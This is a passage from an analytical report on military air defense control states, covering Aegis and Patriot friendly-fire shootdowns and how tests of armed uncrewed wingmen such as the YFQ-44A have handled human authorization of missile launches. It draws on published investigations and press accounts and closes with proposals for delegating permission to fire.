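The Navy's investigation describes many failures before the launch. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link connecting the ships and fighters, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had also been unreliable for weeks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and an airborne early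 warning aircraft had a faulty radar.

The crew was poorly prepared to notice the mistake. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped plan that night's strikes. Its watch team did not properly understand when the aircraft would return or by what route, and observers aboard believed all the aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

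Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" in light of all the information available to him. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. In its own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that people aboard did not challenge a wrong judgment firmly enough.

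The published accounts give neither the control state nor the Aegis mode, and the Navy redacted much of the investigation before releasing it. The accounts' emphasis on the captain's decision suggests that Auto-Special did not launch the missiles on its own. Auto-SM may still have drawn attention to the tracks, or the crew may have worked entirely by hand. As with Vincennes, a stricter control state would probably not have stopped the engagement, because the crew believed that missiles were approaching.

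It is also unclear how long the captain had to decide, but the accounts are more precise about the opportunity to stop. At 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what others had taken for an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. The launches came about a minute apart, so a prompt order might have been too late for the second jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

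Automation and human judgment both failed here. The equipment did not provide information that would have identified the jets, and the people on watch did not know that the IFF system was failing. Navy officials later traced part of the IFF problem to Aegis software on other ships as well, and the service has spent more than $55 million correcting the system's faults. Yet investigators found that "multiple data points" should still have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Replacing the captain with an automatic rule would not necessarily have helped, since it would have received the same "unknown" label.

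### The Navy's approach and the Army's

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with the Army's Patriot to show how organizations' habits affect the way they use similar machines. The two are closely related. Montgomery writes that in the late 1960s the Pentagon considered merging the programs that became Aegis and Patriot, but found that "complete commonality was not practical". Both systems can identify targets automatically, prepare an engagement for a person to approve, or fire unless a person intervenes.

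The Army and Navy set up Patriot and Aegis differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the Army's training relied too much on drills and too little on judgment. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is operating automatically. Its training places responsibility on the people on watch. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's practice as biased toward the system and the Navy's toward the human. They conclude that neither approach removes the risk of a fatal mistake, citing Vincennes and Patriot's friendly fire accidents in 2003.

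This comparison better explains who makes the decision than what they believe when they make it. The Navy's 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and recommends sending aircraft to inspect a contact that does not answer. But if time is short, it continues, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew following that advice would make the decision themselves but still treat a missing electronic reply as evidence of hostility. They would also come close to ignoring weapons tight, unless the rules of engagement accepted that assumption as identification.

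Kahn and colleagues published their study in November 2024, a month before Gettysburg fired. The later investigation found that people throughout the cruiser's chain of command had trusted the ship's technology too much, which complicates the contrast drawn in the study. Aegis failed to show that the jets were friendly, and nobody aboard stopped the engagement. This resembles what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation has not alerted them.

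A few accidents cannot show which service has the safer policy. Patriot crews also defend against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for a decision, so the Army had a reason to prefer automatic firing that was unrelated to excessive trust in automation. The comparison does show that a Navy captain and an Army battery commander could receive the same "weapons tight" order under very different arrangements. The captain's team was expected to approve each shot, while the commander's battery was expected to fire automatically unless its operators stopped it.

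## Control states and automatic engagement in Patriot

When the first Patriot batteries entered service in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Crews first used it in combat against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it over the next decade. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets that they had mistaken for missiles, killing three people.

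### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. The radar tracks an object, and the software classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The operators see a symbol for that class on their screens. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how people supervise air defense systems, lists some of the clues the software uses: the object's flight profile, its point of origin and whether it keeps to the rules for that airspace.

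*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps the operators with the engagement, but one of them must authorize the system to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

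Operators can do little to influence the automatic mode apart from stopping an engagement. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". An "engage hold" order can exempt one target, but someone must first suspect that the target is friendly. Crews can also put their launchers on standby, which blocks every launch.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defense system of the early 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley calls its software "brittle" in those conditions, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. His early studies supported the view that crews should not use the automatic mode against conventional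 air threats.

The Army changed its practice because upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and those engagements were too fast and complex for the semi-automatic mode. Patriot's success rate in the 1991 Gulf War is unclear. Bode and Watts cite official claims that it destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but also a congressional report that put the figure below 9 percent. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army still came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience.

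### How a wrong label brings the wrong permission

An order that puts a battery under weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons tight for aircraft works only if the software or the crew labels each track correctly. The table shows what could happen under such an order to a friendly jet with a broken transponder, the device that answers electronic queries.

| Label on the friendly jet | Permission that applies | May the battery fire? |
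|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, identity unknown | Weapons tight | Not until someone declares the track hostile |
| Ballistic missile | Weapons free | Yes, because nobody has identified the track as friendly |
| Anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | Self-defense | Yes, under any control state |

The jet can lose its protection even if no one changes the control state, and the crew would be following orders in every row of the table. A stricter control state for aircraft would not protect the jet, because the battery no longer classifies it as an aircraft.

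The arrangement in Iraq had the same weakness. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, published a summary of its classified report on Patriot's performance there. Patriot's role was to defend against ballistic missiles and, in self-defense, against anti-radiation missiles, but it had "no assigned air defense role". The Board describes these as roles rather than control states, but they had a similar effect. Jets should have been safe from Patriot, but one mislabeled as either type of missile could become a permitted target.

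Engineers could reduce such errors by narrowing the criteria for each class of missile, but the system would then miss some real missiles. Bode and Watts explain that systems like Patriot look for a range of possible flight profiles because an attacking missile may fly a little slower than expected or arrive from another angle. A wider range of profiles makes it more likely that a friendly jet will at some point match one.

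### Three incidents in 2003

Patriot was involved in three friendly fire incidents within 12 days. British and American investigators published more about the two shootdowns than about the F-16 incident, and the published findings do not include a control state for any of the three.

| | British Tornado, 22 March | US Air Force F-16, 25 March | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Software and crew took the jet for an anti-radiation missile | Pilot took the Patriot battery for an enemy missile system | Two batteries and their command center reported a ballistic missile |
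| Patriot mode | Uncertain | Unknown | Automatic for ballistic missiles, with launchers on standby |
| Control state | Unknown; the crew fired under self-defense rules | Unknown | Unknown |
| Contact with higher command | Indirect, by radio relay | Unknown | Direct contact with the command center |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Unknown | Unknown |

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry, is the fullest account of the Tornado shootdown. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 5,500 meters when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

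A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track electronically and got no reply. The criteria in Patriot's software covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

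The jet did not answer because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew followed the published speed and height for returning aircraft, but they did not know the transponder had failed, so they could not use the procedure for that. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the lack of these codes as a contributory factor, although having them might not have saved the jet if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

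The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links. The inquiry calls this autonomous operation, although it would not meet the current joint definition of that term. The crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

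The Ministry of Defence does not state which mode the Patriot was in, but it writes that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide, which suggests that a person authorized the shot. Bode and Watts, however, write that US forces used Patriot in automatic mode during the invasion. The mode matters because the inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An operator's failure to act would therefore probably have saved the jet in semi-automatic mode, but would have let the system fire in automatic mode.

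The American investigators put more weight on the transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command found that the transponder's failure had led Patriot to misidentify the jet. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it criticized the rules themselves. The defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that they were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft without a working transponder. Weapons hold would probably not have protected the jet either, since the crew fired in self-defense.

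Three days later, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. Bode and Watts write that the pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the jet, fired back and destroyed the battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports more narrowly that the fighter bombed a radar. The Defense Science Board confirms only that a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile system.

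It is unclear whether Patriot had classified the F-16 as a missile or was only tracking it. Either way, the battery's control state could not have protected the battery from the pilot. If the standard for self-defense is permissive enough, two friendly units can each have permission to fire at the other.

**The F/A-18.** After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not engage a track until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

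The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook a Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which also labeled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for itself and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile. The command center ordered two missiles launched, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

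In Hawley's account, by contrast, the tactical director at the battalion's command center ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for an engagement. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a Central Command finding that the center had ordered a battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version of the order. But it also quotes a passage about the need to launch a countermissile quickly, which suggests that the staff did want to fire. The public evidence does not establish what the director intended.

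If Hawley is right, the standby order created a new danger. The command "ready" would have only prepared a battery in semi-automatic mode to fire, but in automatic mode it had the effect of an order to fire. Commanders had in effect added a local weapons hold, which was safe to lift only if the person lifting it remembered which mode the battery was in.

The accounts also disagree about the original error. In the Post's summary, the batteries mistook a real aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track where there was no real object. The interceptor flew toward the supposed missile, switched on its seeker as it approached and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, identifying the jet perfectly might not have saved it, because the crew was not aiming at it. The second battery's report would also have been weak confirmation if the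 same interference had affected both radars.

Communications with higher command did not prevent the mistake. Those who fired on the Tornado had too little information from other units, while the crews who fired on the F/A-18 received information that reinforced their error. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. According to the Post, Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted.

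### What the Defense Science Board found

The Board judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Any assessment of automatic fire should consider this record as well as the two jets Patriot shot down.

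The number of friendly aircraft also matters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Because there were only nine real missiles to engage, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, even though an error rate of one in 20,000 flights might look excellent in a test. The true error rate per encounter is unknown, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

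The Board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems did not share and compare their tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

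The Board recommended giving operators more control over a battery's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft. Some of these remedies appropriately lie outside the battery, because its crew cannot tell that a pilot's transponder has failed or supply codes that it was never sent.

### Why operators could not supervise the system

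Hawley does not expect operators to solve the problem by watching more carefully. When software takes over the engagement, operators monitor it instead of controlling it, and people are bad at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for help after the losses, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

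During that minute, the operators have to work out what is happening and decide whether the software is wrong. They need to know how it classifies tracks, where it tends to fail and what other aircraft are nearby. But operators get little practice when the software usually makes these judgments. Hawley argues that more automation can therefore require more expertise, though organizations often expect it to require less.

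The Army cut training and experience after 1991, which was the opposite of what this argument implies. The British inquiry found that the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not how to recognize false alarms. Bode and Watts cite an account by the weapons analyst Paul Scharre that a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

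Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley had reason to remember the episode favorably, but his explanation has some support from the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which also criticized the training and the reliance on automation.

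Hawley argues that even with a person in the control station, an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system "a de facto fully automated system", because nobody can tell when to stop it. Bode and Watts note that US law has since 1987 required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defenses use lethal force, but has never defined the phrase. Hawley writes that officials often claim to have met such requirements when they have little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

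Bode and Watts go further, concluding that human control over individual engagements has become "meaningless" in some situations and that militaries have accepted this without discussing it openly. They want international law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output. According to published accounts, the crew that shot down the Tornado did not know enough about the situation, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case may not have understood how the system selected targets.

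Their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion, because they examine only cases in which air defense systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Those cases cannot show how often operators noticed a mistake and stopped it, and there seems to be no public count of such interventions in Iraq. The cases do show that crews with the formal power to intervene can still fail to prevent a mistaken engagement when they have a minute or less to act, poor information and training that discourages doubt.

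### What changed afterward

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the most drastic change. After the second shootdown, it withdrew their engagement authority, even for self-defense. This was stricter than weapons hold. A battery could now fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorized it, which Hawley considers impractical against many ballistic missiles. Patriot did not launch again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived, so the new rule was not tested against them.

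Similar restrictions were still in place in January 2017, when Hawley described what commanders were actually delegating. The joint doctrine published three months later favors leaving ballistic missile engagements to the batteries, but it describes what a commander may delegate rather than actual practice.

The Army also added checks to the sequence of decisions before a launch. Training began to include incidents like those in Iraq, and instructors taught trainees to question the software's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

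Hawley doubts that the rest went far enough. Training had not become substantially longer, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Normal Army personnel practices still moved people out of the control station before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new software, crews continued to make errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's assessment is almost ten years old and may not describe current crews.

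The British changes dealt mainly with the aircraft. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of transponder failure. These measures are attractive because they give the pilot time to follow the failed-transponder procedure before coming within range of a battery, instead of relying on a Patriot operator to detect the problem in one minute.

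### When missiles arrive faster than people can decide

Hawley thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary when an enemy launches so many ballistic missiles at once that the operators cannot keep up. Suppose 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. One operator would need three minutes to check them all, and two would need 90 seconds even if they split the tracks evenly. By then some of the missiles would have landed. Operators who insist on approving every shot in such an attack trust the system too little, and people on the ground may die as a result.

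The two shootdowns in Iraq do not seem to have happened under the pressure of a large attack. The investigators describe a single supposed missile in each case, and Iraq fired only nine missiles at defended areas in a month. But a crew cannot know whether the first missile will be the only one. If it waits for a large attack before switching to automatic mode, it may switch too late.

Commanders could reserve automatic fire for ballistic missiles and require approval to engage aircraft and anti-radiation missiles. This might have saved the Tornado if Patriot was in automatic mode that night, but not the F/A-18, which Patriot engaged automatically after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. Commanders could also keep friendly aircraft out of areas where automatic fire is permitted. That would give more protection against both kinds of error, but it may be impossible when the battery is defending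 the base the aircraft must return to.

The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. In such a war, crews would have more reason to use automatic fire, and commanders would find it harder to keep friendly aircraft clear of it.

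## How armed uncrewed wingmen have been commanded in tests

Patriot's automatic mode has been used in combat, but the public evidence on how people command armed uncrewed wingmen comes from tests. In some tests an aircraft launched a missile, while in others a real or simulated pilot directed aircraft that launched nothing. The US Air Force does not appear to have announced a test in which a fighter pilot in the air ordered a wingman to fire a real missile.

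The table compares the four main American tests. It omits two important points, who declared the target hostile and which data link carried the orders, because both are unclear in all four.

| Test | Target | Who found it | Who authorized the shot | What the aircraft did itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy BQM-177As, December 2025 | Two simulated aircraft | Unclear | No shot reported | Flew the mission and responded to intruders |
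| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Simulated | Unclear; software received a track | A human operator | Carried out the launch sequence |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No real shot reported | Worked out maneuvers and simulated combat tasks |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Simulated | Unclear | Probably a human operator | Unclear |

### The YFQ-44A's missile shot

In the most fully described test, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in California. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, and the company's Lattice software received a target track. An operator then "tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and it fired as instructed.

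In the test, a person picked out one target and ordered a wingman to attack it, which resembles the "engage" order that a missile battery receives. The test therefore demonstrated a fire control order reaching a wingman, but not a wingman applying a control state.

Shushnar does not say where the track came from or who had labeled it hostile. The target was simulated, so the test team presumably knew what it was before the aircraft took off. The Patriot crews in Iraq made their mistakes in identifying targets, when they and their software took friendly jets for missiles. A shot at a simulated target of known identity provides little evidence of whether a wingman's operator would do better.

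The operator's location is also unclear. Shushnar called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which could describe either the distance to the target or the link between operator and aircraft. If he meant the link, the order must have passed through a satellite or another relay, which would add a point of failure. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, declined to give Breaking Defense more details, citing operational security.

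Breaking Defense calls the missile a live munition, while an Air Force spokesperson quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) called it inert. Both descriptions could be right if the missile had a working motor but no warhead. The difference does not affect who authorized the launch.

### A human decision and "pilot-defined parameters"

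The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the program's aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon, and that operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times.

In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical major weapon programs, said the tests showed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is consistent with the promise if a person decides to attack and the aircraft handles the steps that follow, such as moving into position and choosing the moment of release.

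How much the promise rules out depends on what the parameters may contain. A pilot might order a wingman to attack track 12 once it comes within 40 kilometers, but not to fire across a border. This is a fire control order with conditions attached. The pilot has chosen the target, and the software chooses when to fire. The pilot might instead order the wingman to attack any aircraft declared hostile north of a certain line during the next ten minutes. This is a standing permission, much like weapons tight, but the pilot has still defined the parameters. An official could therefore argue that a human made the decision to release weapons, only earlier and in general terms.

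The Air Force probably means something like the order about track 12. Shushnar described an attack on a single target, and "exclusively with a human operator" would be a strange description of an aircraft that selects its own targets. However, a press release does not bind a commander as rules of engagement do, and this one does not specify how narrow the human decision must be or how long it remains valid.

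The promise of control "at all times" also depends on a working link between the operator and the aircraft. The Air Force did not explain what the YFQ-44A would have done if that link had failed after the operator gave the order but before the missile left the wing. It did report earlier flights in which the aircraft carried an inert missile without releasing it. Those flights tested the data link between the aircraft and its weapon, and whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely in a simulated environment. The two links are separate, and either could fail while the other still worked.

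### Missile shots by other aircraft

General Atomics' YFQ-42A was the second American aircraft to fire. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that it launched an AIM-120 at a digital target over the China Lake range in California in November 2026. The YFQ-44A had fired from a rail under its wing, whereas the YFQ-42A released its missile from inside the fuselage. Carrying missiles internally helps keep an armed aircraft hard to detect on radar.

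Less information is available about who commanded this shot. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force on earlier flights that checked the aircraft's response to operator commands, but it does not report who supplied the target or ordered the launch. A human operator presumably gave the order, because the Air Force's promise in July covered the whole program. This is an inference from stated policy, which is weaker evidence than a description of the test would be.

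In December 2025, before either American aircraft had fired an AIM-120, the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing launched one from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet, and hit a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet target drone, according to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Because the target was real, a person or a system had to detect and track it.

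The MQ-28 may not have found the target itself. Before the test, European Security & Defence described a plan for it to engage a target beyond visual range, with another platform pointing out the target. The same article mentions exercises completed in June 2025 in which MQ-28s shared data with one another and flew with an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft. Trevithick does not say whether the shot followed the plan, who declared the target hostile, who authorized the launch or how the order reached the MQ-28.

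Earlier in the same month, a Turkish Kizilelma launched two Gökdoğan air-to-air missiles, one at a physical target drone. Trevithick's account of that test is equally brief about command. The Australian and Turkish tests therefore provide evidence that an uncrewed jet can engage another aircraft, but less evidence about who makes the decision to engage.

### Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

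The October 2026 flight, in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, was closer to how the Air Force intends to use wingmen. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback", according to ExecutiveGov. It did not disclose the maneuvers, the simulated combat tasks or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

Because of that omission, "simulated combat tasks" could mean that the pilot approved a simulated missile launch against a named target, that the software chose the target within an area the pilot had assigned, or that the tasks didn't involve weapons.

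Companies have published more about the equipment in earlier flights. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone standing in for a future wingman, over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* reports that the pilot used a tablet and the two aircraft communicated through L3Harris radios and a data link called BANSHEE. The companies paid for the demonstration themselves. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, appears to describe the same flight and emphasizes that the interface was simple enough for a pilot flying alone.

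In another test with an F-22 and an MQ-20, flown from Edwards, the F-22 pilot used a tactical data link to order the MQ-20 to perform maneuvers, fly to waypoints and carry out a combat air patrol, according to Army Recognition. The same equipment could plausibly be used to give or withdraw permission to fire, but sending a patrol order does not demonstrate that.

The number of wingmen each pilot controls may matter as much as the equipment. European Security & Defence reports that observers long presumed two to five wingmen for each crewed fighter. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said testing and simulation had shown that one aircraft could control more than that. A Lockheed Martin manager had earlier claimed up to eight. A pilot who had to approve every shot by eight aircraft could face the same queue of decisions as a Patriot operator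 in a mass raid, while also flying a fighter. The October flight could not test that workload because it involved only one wingman.

### The Navy's target drones

NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a US Navy demonstration on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. Hivemind, autonomy software from Shield AI, controlled two BQM-177As, small jets that normally serve as targets for gunners and missile crews. The software was also connected to a simulation containing a virtual F/A-18 and two adversary aircraft.

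The virtual F/A-18 led the mission and directed the two drones to defend designated patrol locations. When the simulated adversaries tried to enter them, the drones "responded according to their mission tasking". An official involved said it was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator.

Of all the American tests, this one was structured most like a control state. The leader assigned an area in advance, and the drones then reacted to aircraft that appeared in it. But NAVAIR does not explain whether the leader had to approve each response, or whether "responded" meant a simulated attack or only an approach. It also does not describe any weapon or permission to fire. Someone could build a standing permission on this behavior, but the Navy has not claimed to have done so.

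The Navy tried another way of giving orders at the Gray Flag 2026 exercise, also at Point Mugu. Personnel wrote a mission plan setting out what an MQ-20 should do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched it carry out the instructions (Ceder, 2026). The approach resembles the scheduled changes that an Army battery must make even after it loses contact with headquarters. Such a plan could in principle include a weapons hold from 0400 to 0430, but Ceder doesn't mention one and describes the plan only as directions for the aircraft.

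### What the autonomy architecture standardizes

In most combat aircraft, one company controls how the software and the airframe fit together. The Air Force wants to be able to change the software without changing the aircraft, so it developed the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). This government-owned framework separates the mission software from the vehicle. A company that builds to A-GRA should be able to put its software on another company's jet.

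Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reports that the Air Force used the A-GRA framework to integrate software from RTX's Collins business with the YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI with the YFQ-44A. Only the Collins combination had flown at the time of the report. The Air Force announced the integration on 12 February 2026, according to the Air Force Test Center. In June the Air Force said it was creating a competitive marketplace for mission software from six vendors. NAVAIR also reports progress in implementing A-GRA interfaces, so Air Force and Navy wingmen may eventually share them.

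A common meaning for each control state matters more when several companies supply the software. Two identical jets flying side by side could respond differently to the same "weapons tight" order if one company's program treated a missing electronic reply as evidence of hostility and the other's did not. A-GRA would be a natural place to settle such questions, since every supplier has to build to it.

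It is unclear whether A-GRA has fields for control states or permission to fire. In statements quoted by Defense One, Air Force officials discuss competition, rapid updates and freedom from dependence on a single supplier, but mention neither control states nor permission to fire. This omission does not show that A-GRA lacks such fields, because procurement announcements seldom list the messages in a technical standard. Answering the question would require the interface documents.

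### Whether a person authorized every shot

No wingman in these tests is publicly known to have fired under a standing permission, but it is harder to establish that a person approved every launch. Shushnar's account of the YFQ-44A describes an operator ordering an attack on a particular target, which indicates human approval, and the Air Force's stated principle supports the same conclusion for the YFQ-42A. The short accounts of the Australian and Turkish shots do not show whether a person approved those launches.

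Human approval on a test range would be weak evidence about wartime practice, because test staff have strong safety reasons to clear each launch of a new aircraft, whatever its software can do. White's remark suggests that the YFQ-44A can already complete much of the firing sequence without help. If so, giving it standing permission to fire might require changing its orders more than its software, although identifying real targets would remain a separate and largely untested problem.

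## What each state would permit an uncrewed wingman to do

There has been no public test of a standing permission, so any account of what the three states would let a wingman do has to rest on doctrine and proposals. Military writers disagree about whether a person must approve every shot. Will Thibeau, an analyst at the Claremont Institute, recommends using the control states for autonomous weapons in general, not specifically for wingmen.

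### Published proposals

Air Force generals at first described letting the wingman attack only targets a person had chosen. In DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, an article from before 2023, Major General Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command described a person choosing a track, sending it to the wingman and having the wingman engage it. He compared the aircraft to an extension of the pilot's weapons bay. General Kunkel imagined an airman going through the potential targets and ordering "live, live, die", which would tell the wingman to spare the first two and attack the third. Under this procedure, no control state would give the wingman freedom to fire, because each attack needs its own order.

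Jobe called this keeping a human "on the loop", a phrase that often describes a machine that proceeds unless somebody stops it. The procedure he described is stricter because the wingman does not attack until a person acts.

Hurley (2026), an Air Force major and F-15 instructor pilot, divides the decision more finely in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*. He wants planners to specify for each mission which decisions they keep, which they leave to the pilot and which tasks they give to the machine. In one example, a wingman supplies sensor data to help identify an aircraft, but only people may declare it hostile or clear a weapon for release. He also suggests that if the wingman loses track of its target during an engagement, the operator may need to confirm that it has found the same aircraft again. Under that rule, an approval would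 lapse when the wingman lost its target.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, would permit much more. Deveraux argues that people exercise judgment when they plan an attack as well as when they approve a shot. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful engagement, a commander could launch an autonomous weapon and let it select its own targets. The staff would set its flight path, engagement area, target types and maximum time without human contact. The rank needed to release it would depend on the theater and the weapon. A division or joint task force might control systems that operate deep in enemy territory, while a battalion might control less controversial ones.

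Deveraux builds on an argument by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, that human judgment is sufficient when the weapon's use follows from a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. A strike on a known air defense site meets that test easily. A wingman on patrol is a harder case because nobody has decided to attack yet, and the commander has decided only what the wingman should do if certain aircraft appear.

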